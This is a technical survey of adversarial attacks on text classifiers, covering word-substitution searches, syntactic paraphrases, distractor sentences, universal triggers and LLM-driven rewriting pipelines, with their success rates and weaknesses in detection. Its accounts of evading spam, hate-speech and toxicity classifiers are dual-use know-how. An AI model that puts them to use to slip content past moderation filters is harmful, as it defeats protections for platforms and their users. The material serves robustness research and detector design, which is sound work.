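On IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4%, using 454 queries per review and changing 4.4% of the words. TextFooler reduced it to 13.6%, using 1,134 queries and changing 6.1% of the words. The reviews averaged 215 words, and BERT-Attack uses one query per word to rank the words, so ranking took nearly half of its queries. Li, Ma and colleagues report that the attack took 16 seconds per review, but TextAttack's implementation comes with a warning that it is very slow.

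### Why fluent replacements can reverse the meaning

A masked language model estimates which words are likely in a context, and opposites often fit the same context. In "the food was good", the model may propose "bad" for "good", which keeps the sentence fluent but reverses its sentiment. Leaving the original word visible, as BERT-Attack does, makes this less likely but does not prevent it. Li, Ma and colleagues therefore use a dictionary to remove antonyms in sentiment tasks, but they still list antonyms among the attack's weaknesses.

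The search makes the problem worse because it selects for candidates that lower the victim's confidence in the original label. Replacing "good" with "bad" will lower an accurate sentiment classifier's confidence more than replacing it with a true synonym, so the search is likely to choose a reversal if one gets past the filters. The attack then counts as a success even though the victim's new label is correct.

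Human readers found some loss of meaning in the attacked texts. In tests by Li, Ma and colleagues, the readers' majority label was correct for 91% of original IMDB reviews and 85% of attacked ones. On MNLI, an entailment dataset, accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. Changing "some" to "many" in a premise barely affects fluency, but it can change what the premise entails.

### The genetic attack

TextFooler never undoes a replacement, even if later ones make it unnecessary. The genetic attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma et al., 2018) can undo one because it works on a population of 60 altered versions of the text.

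The attack makes every change in the same way. It picks a word at random, favouring words with many near neighbours in the counter-fitted vector space, and finds up to eight neighbours within a fixed distance. It uses a separate language model to choose the four that best fit the surrounding words. It then tries each one in the text, queries the victim model, and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the target wrong label.

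It creates the first 60 versions by applying this operation to the original text 60 times. In each generation, it scores every version by the probability of the target label and stops if the best one has flipped the victim's answer. Otherwise, it keeps the best version unchanged and produces 59 children. For each child, it picks two parents, favoring versions with better scores, and takes each word at random from either parent. It then applies the same operation to the child. A child can inherit an original word from one parent, which undoes a replacement made in the other.

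The attack fails if it has not succeeded after 20 generations or if it changes more than 20% of the words (25% in entailment tasks). On IMDB reviews of up to 100 words, it succeeded on 97% and changed 14.7% of the words. Repeating the basic operation without a population succeeded on 52%.

One weakness is that the meaning can drift when the attack changes the same word several times. Each new word need only be close to the one it replaces, not to the original. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, linked every word to its permitted neighbours and found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary belonged to one connected group, which included "good", "excellent", "bad" and "terrible".

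Their faster version of the attack takes all candidates from the neighbours of the original word and allows one replacement per position. The language model's scores are based on the original sentence, so the attack does not have to recompute them in every generation. They used a faster language model too, but attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews still took over three hours. In TextAttack's version, Morris and colleagues also forbid repeated changes to the same position. Crossing two parents can produce a child that breaks the constraints even if both parents satisfy them, so Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, check each child and try again if it fails.

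Jia and colleagues could also test how many vulnerable texts the search missed. They trained a network to resist substitutions and proved that, for 74.2% of IMDB reviews, no permitted combination would make it wrong. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 75.0%, so at most 0.8% of all the reviews were vulnerable ones that the attack missed. This check is not possible for ordinary networks, because the method can prove almost nothing about them. Researchers are still working on such proofs, as in *S-GBT* (2026).

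*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) presents a later genetic attack for cases where the attacker sees only the predicted label, not the probabilities. The attack first replaces up to 30% of the words with random synonyms, stopping once the label flips. It then restores original words one at a time as long as the label stays wrong, and passes the result to a genetic algorithm.

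### Particle swarms and sememes

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) changed both the source of replacement words and the search method. Its candidates come from HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. One word may replace another if they are the same part of speech and at least one sense of the first has the same sememes as a sense of the second.

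This rule gives an average of 11 substitutes per word on SST-2, compared with about three from WordNet. In "She breaks the pie dish", WordNet has no synonym for "pie", while HowNet gives "cake", "pizza", "cheese", "ham" and dozens more. Most of these are other foods rather than synonyms, so swapping them should not affect whether a review is positive, but it could easily change the answer in an entailment task.

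The attack searches with particle swarm optimisation, a method inspired by flocks of birds. It uses 60 "particles", each a version of the text, and scores them by the probability of the target label. It records the highest-scoring version that each particle has reached and the highest-scoring version overall. The particles then move towards these two versions by copying words from them.

For each position d in the text, a particle has a number v_d, its velocity, which determines how likely it is to copy the word there. The attack updates it as

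v_d ← ω·v_d + (1 − ω)·[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)],

where x_d is the particle's current word, p_d is the word in its own best version, and g_d is the word in the swarm's best version. The function I is 1 if the two words match and −1 if they don't. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the course of the search, so old velocities gradually matter less. When a particle moves, it copies the word at position d with probability 1/(1 + exp(−v_d)). For example, if v_d was 0, ω is 0.8 and the current word differs from both best versions, the new v_d is −0.4 and the chance of copying is about 40%.

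A particle is more likely to move towards its own best version early in the search, and towards the swarm's best version later. After each round, the attack may also replace a word at random. The chance of this falls as more words change, and reaches zero when half the words differ from the original.

Zang and colleagues tested the two changes separately against BERT on SST-2:

| Source of words | Success with PWWS's greedy search | Success with particle swarm |
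|---|---|---|
| WordNet synonyms | 64.6% | 80.9% |
| HowNet sememes | 74.8% | 91.2% |

Each change raised the success rate by 10 to 16 percentage points. However, the greedy search in this comparison is a fairly weak one.

### What each search costs

New attacks often change the candidates, the constraints and the search together, which makes it hard to tell why one attack succeeds more often than another. Yoo, Morris and colleagues compared searches using the same candidates and constraints. The table shows their results for BERT on Yelp with WordNet synonyms. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text.

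| Search | Success rate | Queries per success | Words changed | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by deletion (as in TextFooler) | 54.3% | 238 | 9.4% | 98.8% |
| Greedy, ranked by the PWWS score | 58.2% | 395 | 6.1% | 66.1% |
| Greedy, testing every word at each step | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% | 49.9% |
| Beam search, keeping eight versions | 67.3% | 9,674 | 4.5% | 46.4% |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 6.7% | 77.3% |
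| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 9.7% | 111.0% |

The last two columns include only texts on which every search succeeded, so the differences are not due to some searches being measured on harder texts.

Ranking saves queries because it sets the order of replacement only once. For a text of W words with T substitutes each, the number of queries in a ranked search is roughly proportional to W × T, while a greedy search that retests every word at each step needs up to W² × T. The difference is small for a single sentence but large for a long review.

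The population searches seem to use a lot of queries for what they achieve. The genetic algorithm made more than five times as many queries as the full greedy search and succeeded slightly less often. The particle swarm had the highest success rate, but it needed 122 times as many queries as the search ranked by deletion. On the short MR sentences with HowNet candidates, the particle swarm succeeded on 82.4% of texts, compared with 81.2% for beam search and 73.6% for the PWWS ranking. Beam search would therefore probably have achieved much of the gain that Zang and colleagues found over greedy search.

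The order in which the attack replaced words had little effect in some of these tests. With WordNet synonyms, replacing words in random order succeeded on 53.9% of the Yelp reviews, almost the same as ranking them by deletion. This is consistent with the findings of Jin and colleagues, who limited the random version to the same number of changes as the ranked one. Here the random version had no such limit, and it changed 11.2% of the words. With HowNet candidates, however, random order succeeded on only 72.3% of reviews, compared with 91.9% for deletion.

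The choice of candidate replacements and constraints affected the success rate more than the search method did. With words ranked by deletion, the success rate on Yelp was 33.7% for candidates from the counter-fitted vector space, 54.3% for WordNet and 91.9% for HowNet. The similarity checks also differed between these three set-ups, so the gap is not due to the candidates alone.

### Design choices and the traces they leave

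The table summarises the attacks as their designers describe them.

| Attack | Candidate source | Main constraints | Search | Access to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted word vectors | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, ranked by deletion | Probabilities |
| PWWS | WordNet, plus named entities | Entities must be of the same type | Greedy, ranked by saliency and probability change | Probabilities |
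| BERT-Attack | Masked language model, original word visible | No stop words, no antonyms in sentiment tasks, limit on words changed, sentence similarity | Greedy, ranked by masking | Output scores |
| BAE | Masked language model, original word hidden | Sentence similarity, part of speech for replacements | Greedy, ranked by deletion | Probabilities |
| Genetic | Counter-fitted word vectors | Distance between words, language-model score, limit on words changed | Genetic algorithm | Probabilities |
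| Faster genetic | Neighbours of the original word only | As above, with one change per position | Genetic algorithm | Probabilities |
| Particle swarm | HowNet sememes | Part of speech, limit on words changed | Particle swarm | Probabilities |
| Hard-label genetic | Synonyms | Similarity guides which words to restore | Random start, restoration, then genetic algorithm | Predicted label only |

Attacks that use a thesaurus or word vectors often insert rare words. These sources offer both common and rare synonyms, and the search selects the ones that cause the victim model to make errors. Rare words probably cause errors more often because the model's training data contained fewer examples of them. The detector FGWS relies on this pattern and replaces rare words with common ones. BERT-Attack and BAE should insert fewer rare words because they use masked language models, which give higher probability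 to words that fit the context, but they still insert some. In one text, BERT-Attack changed "I highly recommend it" to "I inordinately recommend it". HowNet can also supply very ordinary words, such as "cake" for "pie", which a frequency check would not flag.

Attacks that replace words also leave words that do not suit their context. TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", whereas BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". On one of the datasets used by Garg and Ramakrishnan, human readers rated the naturalness of TextFooler's texts at 3.17 out of 5, BAE's replacements at 3.91 and the originals at 4.26. A detector that relies on improbable words should therefore detect TextFooler more easily than BAE. The search method also affects how improbable the text becomes. In the Yelp tests,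 particle swarm search raised perplexity more than twice as much as beam search, with the same synonyms available to both.

Adversarial texts often lie close to the decision boundary because the attack stops as soon as the label flips. The genetic attack changed five words in a negative review, including "terrible" to "horrific", and the victim model then classified it as positive with 59.8% confidence. A detector can look for such low confidence, or test whether another small change restores the original label. But a single replacement can move a text far past the boundary. When PWWS changed "nuclear" to "atomic" in a news item about South Korea, the victim model's label changed from science and technology to world news, and its confidence rose from 74.25% to 86.66%.

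## Attacks that rewrite sentences or add text

A word-replacement attack keeps the structure of a text, so anyone with the original can list the changes word by word. Other attacks reorder clauses, add sentences or write new text, and a word-by-word list can't describe those changes.

### Paraphrases with a chosen structure

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) introduced SCPN, a network trained to paraphrase a sentence in a grammatical structure that the user chooses. Its training data was an existing collection of more than 50 million sentence pairs, each consisting of an English sentence from a Czech–English corpus and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart. A parser identified the grammatical structure of every sentence. SCPN received one sentence from a pair and the structure of the other, and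 learned to produce the other sentence.

The user specifies only a template, which is the top two levels of the structure. For example, the template for "She drove home" is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A second network expands the template into a full structure, and SCPN then generates a paraphrase intended to match it.

To attack a classifier, Iyyer and colleagues picked ten templates at random from the twenty most common and generated a paraphrase with each. They discarded paraphrases that shared too few words with the original or differed too much in meaning, as measured by sentence vectors. The attack succeeded if the classifier mislabelled at least one of the remaining paraphrases. The attack therefore needs about ten queries, whereas attacks that replace words often need hundreds.

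The victim model, a small network, correctly classified "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" but misclassified "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". On SST, SCPN fooled the victim on 41.8% of sentences, compared with 20.2% for paraphrases made by translating sentences into Czech and back. On SICK, an entailment dataset of short, simple sentences, the figures were 33.8% and 20.4%. The translated paraphrases mostly swapped words and kept the original structure, so SCPN's changes to sentence structure probably explain much of the difference.

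Crowdworkers gave the original label to about 77% of SCPN's adversarial texts on both datasets. No equivalent figure exists for unaltered sentences, so some of the other 23% may reflect ordinary disagreement among crowdworkers. Some paraphrases clearly lost content, though. In one film review, SCPN dropped the opening words "moody, heartbreaking". An unsuitable template can also change the meaning, as when SCPN turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?"

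Adding SCPN's paraphrases to the victim's training data lowered the attack's success rate on SST from 41.8% to 31.4% without reducing accuracy on the original test set. The training paraphrases and the test attacks used the same templates, so the victim may be no better at handling other sentence structures.

### Distracting sentences

An attacker can also leave the original text intact and add to it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this with SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph. Their main attack, AddSent, builds a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it:

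1. It changes the question's meaning by replacing names and numbers with similar ones and other words with antonyms. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, here "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
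4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, producing up to five versions, and other crowdworkers reject any that are ungrammatical or contradict the real answer. The attack tries each remaining version at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that leads to the victim's worst answer.

AddSent reduced the average F1 score of sixteen models from 75.4% to 36.4%. (F1 here measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, not a detector's performance.) When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely failed, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. A simpler version, AddOneSent, adds one of the approved sentences at random, without querying the model. It still reduced the F1 score of one of these four models from 75.5% to 45.7%.

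People were much less easily misled. Their F1 score fell from 92.6% to 89.2% with AddOneSent and to 79.5% with AddSent. The AddSent figure exaggerates the effect because AddSent picks the worst result from up to five versions, and the more versions people read, the more likely they are to make an ordinary mistake on one of them.

These attacks exploit a weakness that Jia and Liang call overstability. AddSent works if the victim fails to detect a change that matters, such as "NBC" in place of "ABC", whereas a paraphrase works if a change that should not matter alters the victim's output.

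Another attack, AddAny, adds ten words with no regard for grammar. It repeatedly replaces individual added words with common words or words from the question, keeping the replacements that most lower the attacked model's expected score. AddAny reduced the average F1 score of four models to 6.7%, but the text it adds is gibberish.

Training on AddSent's sentences raised one model's F1 score under attack from 34.8% to 70.4%, but the score fell to 39.2% when Jia and Liang used different fake answers and put the added sentence at the beginning of the paragraph. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Later researchers made the distractors more varied or longer, according to *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019). In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*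 (2019), another form of adversarial training, which uses gradients to perturb the model's input, did little to help BERT resist added sentences.

### Universal triggers

AddSent needs a new sentence for each question, whereas a universal trigger is a single phrase that causes errors on many inputs. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) reports that putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

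Finding a trigger requires white-box access to a model. Write t for an input text, t_adv for the trigger, f for the model, ỹ for the wrong label that the attacker wants, and L for the loss, which is low when the model predicts ỹ. The search looks for the trigger that minimises the average loss over all the texts:

min over t_adv of E[ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ].

It begins with a placeholder such as "the the the" and puts it in front of every text in a batch. For each text, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector eᵢ of the i-th trigger token, and then averages these gradients over the batch. If ḡᵢ is the average, replacing the token with one whose vector is e′ should change the average loss by about

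(e′ − eᵢ) · ḡᵢ.

The search computes this estimate for every token in the vocabulary and favours those with the lowest values. HotFlip uses the same kind of approximation, but with the gradient for a single text.

Averaging favours tokens that work on many texts. In this made-up example, each vector has only two numbers, the current token is at (0, 0), and the batch contains three reviews:

| | Gradient | Estimated change with word A, at (−1, 0) | Estimated change with word B, at (0, 1) |
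|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | (0.4, −0.9) | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Review 2 | (0.6, 0.9) | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| Review 3 | (0.5, −0.3) | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Average | (0.5, −0.1) | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Word B would be the best choice for attacking the first review alone, but it would make the second review harder to misclassify. Word A makes all three reviews easier to misclassify, so the trigger search selects it.

Because the estimates are approximate, the search runs the model on the batch with the best few candidates for each position, keeps those with the lowest actual loss, and repeats the process with new batches. For sentiment analysis, Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express sentiment, since otherwise the search could put "amazing" in front of negative reviews. Longer triggers worked better, cutting accuracy on positive reviews to 46% with one word and 13% with ten.

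Once someone has found a trigger, others can use it without access to the victim model. Triggers can also work on models not used in the search. Adding "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis in SNLI, an entailment dataset, reduced accuracy on entailed pairs from 89.49% to 0.03% for one of the models used in the search, and from 90.88% to 0.50% for one that was not.

This trigger works because "nobody" is the word in SNLI's hypotheses most strongly associated with contradiction, and the models had learned that association. However, a reader might also take "nobody" as a negation, which would make the original label wrong. Triggers were much less effective on pairs that were already contradictions, reducing accuracy by 8 to 19 percentage points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot add words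 from every premise.

They also made triggers for SQuAD that contain a false answer. One trigger led a model to answer "january 2014" to 44.0% of "when" questions. Changing the date in the trigger to "april 2015" worked about as well, at 45.3%. When they cut each question to the word "when", the trigger succeeded every time, which suggests that the model was largely matching phrases that resembled a date.

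An ungrammatical trigger like "zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to notice, and an operator who knows the phrase can block it. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple heuristics can detect such triggers and aims to generate natural ones. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already reported triggers that looked natural to human readers and still fooled classifiers.

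### Tests that people write or build from templates

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used crowdworkers to write the attacks. (NLI, or natural language inference, is another name for textual entailment.) They gave each worker a short passage and a label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a model would misclassify. Workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. One passage defined melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat. A worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the passage, but the model predicted entailment.

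Two other people checked each hypothesis that fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements. The hypothesis counted as a verified error if two of them agreed with the writer's label. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on data that included the new examples, and the writers then tried to fool it.

| Round | Model | Examples the model got wrong, before checking | Verified errors |
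|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.68% | 18.33% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 16.59% | 8.07% |
| 3 | Several stronger RoBERTa models | 17.47% | 8.60% |

The model became harder to fool after the first round. The verified error rate rose slightly in the third round, which reflects a wider range of passages, since the rate on Wikipedia passages alone fell to 6.92%. Only about half of the model's apparent errors in the second and third rounds passed the checks.

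The test sets contain only verified errors, but they are poorly suited to evaluating detectors of adversarial text. The workers wrote each hypothesis from scratch, so there is no original version that the model classified correctly. The formal definition of a successful adversarial text requires such an original, and without one a detector has no alteration to find.

Using clean texts from another dataset would not solve this. SNLI's premises are short image captions, while Adversarial NLI's are passages of several sentences, so a detector could separate the two by length or subject and get a high AUROC without learning anything about attacks. Hypotheses that failed to fool the model would be a closer match, but the detector would then predict which examples are difficult for the model, not which ones someone has altered.

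*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that uses three types of test to check specific language skills. One type, the minimum functionality test, uses simple examples with known labels, which testers often generate from templates. For example, the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces sentences like "I didn't love the food". A BERT classifier with 92.7% accuracy on SST-2 failed on 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The test sentences have no clean originals, and they follow a few patterns that a detector could easily learn.

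The other two types of test do alter existing texts. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. A directional test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame" should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

Invariance tests are closer to attacks, but most of their changes do not alter the model's prediction. Changing locations in tweets altered the predictions of Google's sentiment service for 20.8% of tweets and of a RoBERTa classifier for 6.4%. The tweets in these tests have no human labels, so the original prediction may have been wrong. A tweet about flying to Canada is also as ordinary as one about flying to Cuba, so a detector could tell them apart only by the victim model's response.

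### Texts written by language models

Language models can rewrite a text far more freely than SCPN. Na, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Q-FAKER*, designed an attack that never queries the victim model. The attacker must know the victim's task, but not which model it is or what training data it used. Q-FAKER trains a substitute classifier on a different dataset for the same task. It then keeps the first half of the original text, and GPT-2, a language model from 2019, writes the rest. The substitute's gradients steer GPT-2 towards words that favour the wrong label, while GPT-2's ordinary predictions help keep the text fluent. The attack produces only one version of each text.

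Against BERT classifiers, Q-FAKER succeeded on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts from two datasets for detecting sensitive information, but on 5.1% and 0.7% from two spam datasets. Na and colleagues also tried the texts it produced on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On a dataset of toxic posts, it fooled three of the models about 43% of the time and the fourth 8.8%.

Na and colleagues allowed most rival attacks only ten queries per text, and TextFooler and PWWS failed on all four sensitive-information and spam datasets. On most texts, TextFooler would use all ten queries just to rank the words. The results show that these two attacks do not work with so few queries, but not that Q-FAKER is stronger in general.

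Replacing half of a text can easily remove the content that determined its label. In one example, Q-FAKER changed "both frevert and whalley were part of enrons office of the chairman" to "both frevert and whalley were part of the same enrons group". The new sentence no longer names the office, so it may really be less sensitive. In a small check, people labelled 82% of one dataset's adversarial texts correctly, compared with 84% of the originals, but rated how well the adversarial texts kept their meaning at 3.84 out of 5.

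*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) presents two automated pipelines that use larger language models. In the first, Dynamic Deceptor, one model suggests why the victim chose its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores the new text's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the victim still gives the correct label or the similarity is too low, the process repeats, for up to eight rounds. Static Deceptor leaves out the first two models and gives the rewriting model the same general instructions each time. Both pipelines need only the victim's predicted label.

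The victim models were Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, both from 2024, which classified texts from a written instruction without further training. In the main tests, the victim model also filled every role in the pipeline. Sultana and colleagues took 100 texts from each dataset (300 from the second spam dataset) and attacked those that the victim classified correctly.

| Task | Dynamic, Llama-3 | Static, Llama-3 | Dynamic, GPT-4o | Static, GPT-4o |
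|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 63.5% | 74.0% | 51.5% | 25.3% |
| Other spam | 61.3% | 75.4% | 47.4% | 44.1% |
| Hate speech | 98.9% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 92.0% |
| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| False political claims | 100.0% | 100.0% | 65.5% | 63.1% |

An older method, PromptAttack, prompts a language model for typos, synonyms or paraphrases without explaining why the victim model assigned its label. It succeeded on at most 1.15% of texts. With GPT-4o, Dynamic Deceptor cost about 7 cents per text and Static Deceptor about 1.5 cents.

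These success rates probably overstate how often the victim classifiers were wrong, because a language model, not a person, judged whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. In one hate-speech example, the rewriting model had instructions to remove hateful or offensive language. It turned a tweet that used a sexist insult while rating someone out of ten into one that called "this person" a 6. A classifier that no longer labels the tweet as hate speech may well be correct. In another example, a false claim that a congressman was "responsible for" a loan guarantee became a claim that he had "supported" it, which could be true.

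Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten hate speech and toxic comments seemed less aggressive, and that the spam often lost its links and phone numbers. They also found that Static Deceptor had a higher success rate on spam with Llama-3 partly because its texts were much shorter. These texts kept only fragments of the original but still received high similarity scores.

The same problem affects their transfer results. All of the successful hate-speech rewrites also fooled a classifier that the pipeline had never queried. The attack may exploit a weakness common to many models, but the same result would occur if the rewrites were no longer hateful.

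### What is left for a detector to find

Many detectors look for individual words that do not belong. FGWS, for example, depends on rare words, but the rewritten sentence "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure" contains none. *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses gradients to find the words that most influence the victim model's prediction and, if its detector flags the text, replaces those words with common synonyms. The paper limits its method to word-level attacks and mentions an earlier detector designed only for universal triggers. Removing a trigger restores the original input, but a paraphrase contains no separate piece of text to remove.

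Detectors that look for awkward language also struggle. On a set of deceptive product reviews, Q-FAKER's texts had an average perplexity of 26, compared with 194 for PWWS and 1,281 for BERT-Attack. A perplexity check missed more than three quarters of the texts from the two Deceptor pipelines in every test. Human readers rated Q-FAKER's texts as slightly more natural than the originals, many of which were informal or ungrammatical. A detector that flagged unusually polished writing might catch some of these attacks, but it would also flag clean text, because many people now use language models to polish ordinary messages.

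## Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

In TCAB, Asthana and colleagues count changing "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic" as a successful attack, even though the victim model was right to label the new sentence positive. Two typo attacks on the original sentence changed "amateurish" to "amateirish" and "aateurish", and the model labelled the results positive with 82.1% and 91.2% confidence. Those are real errors, because a reader can still tell that the acting is amateurish.

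Fluent word replacements often alter the meaning in this way. In other TCAB examples, BAE changed "never manages" to "still manages" in a complaint about a film's plot, and "dissatisfied" to "satisfied" in the verdict of another review.

Changing a word can alter a text's meaning without altering its correct label. For example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline changes the meaning but not the sentiment. The reverse can also happen. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Changing one word can also make a text harder to read (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020).

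### Human ratings of two attacks

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by TextFooler and the genetic attack preserved the meaning of the text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Earlier studies had often asked how similar the original and altered texts were, but people may call two sentences similar just because they differ by a few words. Morris and colleagues proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

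A grammar checker found more errors after alteration in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural ("a grates, lanky flick"), which occurred 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts. People shown a mixture of original and TextFooler-altered sentences from film reviews correctly guessed which were which 69.2% of the time; chance would give 50%.

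### TF-adjusted

Morris and colleagues then built TF-adjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but applies stricter constraints. They used further human ratings to set the minimum similarity at 0.9 between word vectors and 0.98 between sentence vectors. The version of TextFooler they compared it with used a minimum of 0.5 for word vectors, although the original TextFooler paper gives 0.7. TF-adjusted also rejects replacements that introduce grammatical errors. The table shows the results against BERT.

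| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TF-adjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | no ratings | no ratings | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | no ratings | no ratings | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. The remaining successes include clear errors by the victim model. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped the label from negative to positive. People also found the altered texts harder to spot, and 58.8% of their guesses were correct.

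The threshold for word similarity had the largest effect. Without it, the attack's success rate rose from 10.6% to 52.9% on MR and from 13.9% to 87.1% on IMDB, even though the 0.98 threshold for sentence vectors still applied. The rise was probably larger on IMDB because replacing one word hardly changes the vector of a long review. If so, checking sentence vectors does little to preserve the meaning of long texts. Removing the grammar check made almost no difference.

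A more thorough search did not restore the success rate lost under the strict constraints. With those constraints, a genetic search succeeded on 12.0% of MR sentences, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's greedy search, and used about 160 times as many queries. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to current synonym attacks when the replacements must preserve meaning and grammar.

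Strict thresholds also reject some good replacements, because vector similarity is only a rough guide to whether two words mean the same thing. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, people replaced words in a text while seeing a sentiment classifier's response to each change, and they found many substitutions that fooled the classifier and kept the meaning. TF-adjusted's success rates therefore probably understate how often a valid attack exists.

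TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* urges users to be "EXTREMELY mindful" of the quality of adversarial texts and to base their thresholds on human ratings.

### How often TCAB's attacks keep the label

Asthana and colleagues checked whether the altered texts kept their labels, rather than their meaning, for all twelve of their attacks. They took about 30 altered texts for each combination of attack, victim model and dataset (15 for IMDB). Five crowdworkers rated how positive or toxic each text was on a scale from 1 to 5. The label counted as preserved if the median rating was on the correct side of 3.

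Of 5,581 altered texts, 67.6% kept their labels. The share was 48.3% for a set of tweets about climate change, 50.7% for SST-2 and 52.4% for IMDB, but between 80.7% and 81.3% for the three abuse datasets.

One probable reason for this gap is that toxic comments often contain several insults. When TextBugger changed "moron" to "moon" in a Wikipedia comment, the rest of the comment still called its target a fool. The scoring also favours the abuse datasets. All the abuse texts were toxic before the attack, so a worker who rated every text 4 would confirm every abuse label, but only the positive labels in a sentiment dataset.

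The sentiment figures probably overstate how many labels changed. A median rating of exactly 3 counted as a lost label unless the original label was neutral, and Asthana and colleagues report no ratings of unaltered texts for comparison. DeepWordBug only introduces typos, which rarely reverse a text's sentiment, yet just 58% of its SST-2 texts kept their labels. The figure for BAE was 31%. Both attacks were scored by the same rule, so the gap of 27 percentage points is better evidence that BAE changes true labels than the 31% alone.

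### AdvGLUE

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdvGLUE, a test set intended to have reliable labels. It covers five GLUE tasks: SST-2, the entailment sets MNLI and RTE, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing). It draws on 14 attack methods. Five replace or misspell words (including TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and the particle swarm attack). Another five rephrase sentences or add distracting text. The other four are sets of examples, including Adversarial NLI, that people wrote or built from templates.

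Wang and colleagues generated the word-level attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models, and then filtered the results in four steps:

1. The altered text had to fool all three victims, not just the one that the attack had targeted.
2. The attack could change at most 15% of the words.
3. Five crowdworkers, who had passed a test on clean examples, labelled the text, and at least four had to agree.
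4. The label they agreed on had to be the original one.

They applied similar filters to the attacks that rephrase sentences, but did not have people check the added distractors or the human-written examples. The table shows the average outcomes for candidates from the five word-level attacks.

| Task | Did not fool all three victims | Too many words changed | Workers disagreed | Workers chose another label | Kept |
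|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

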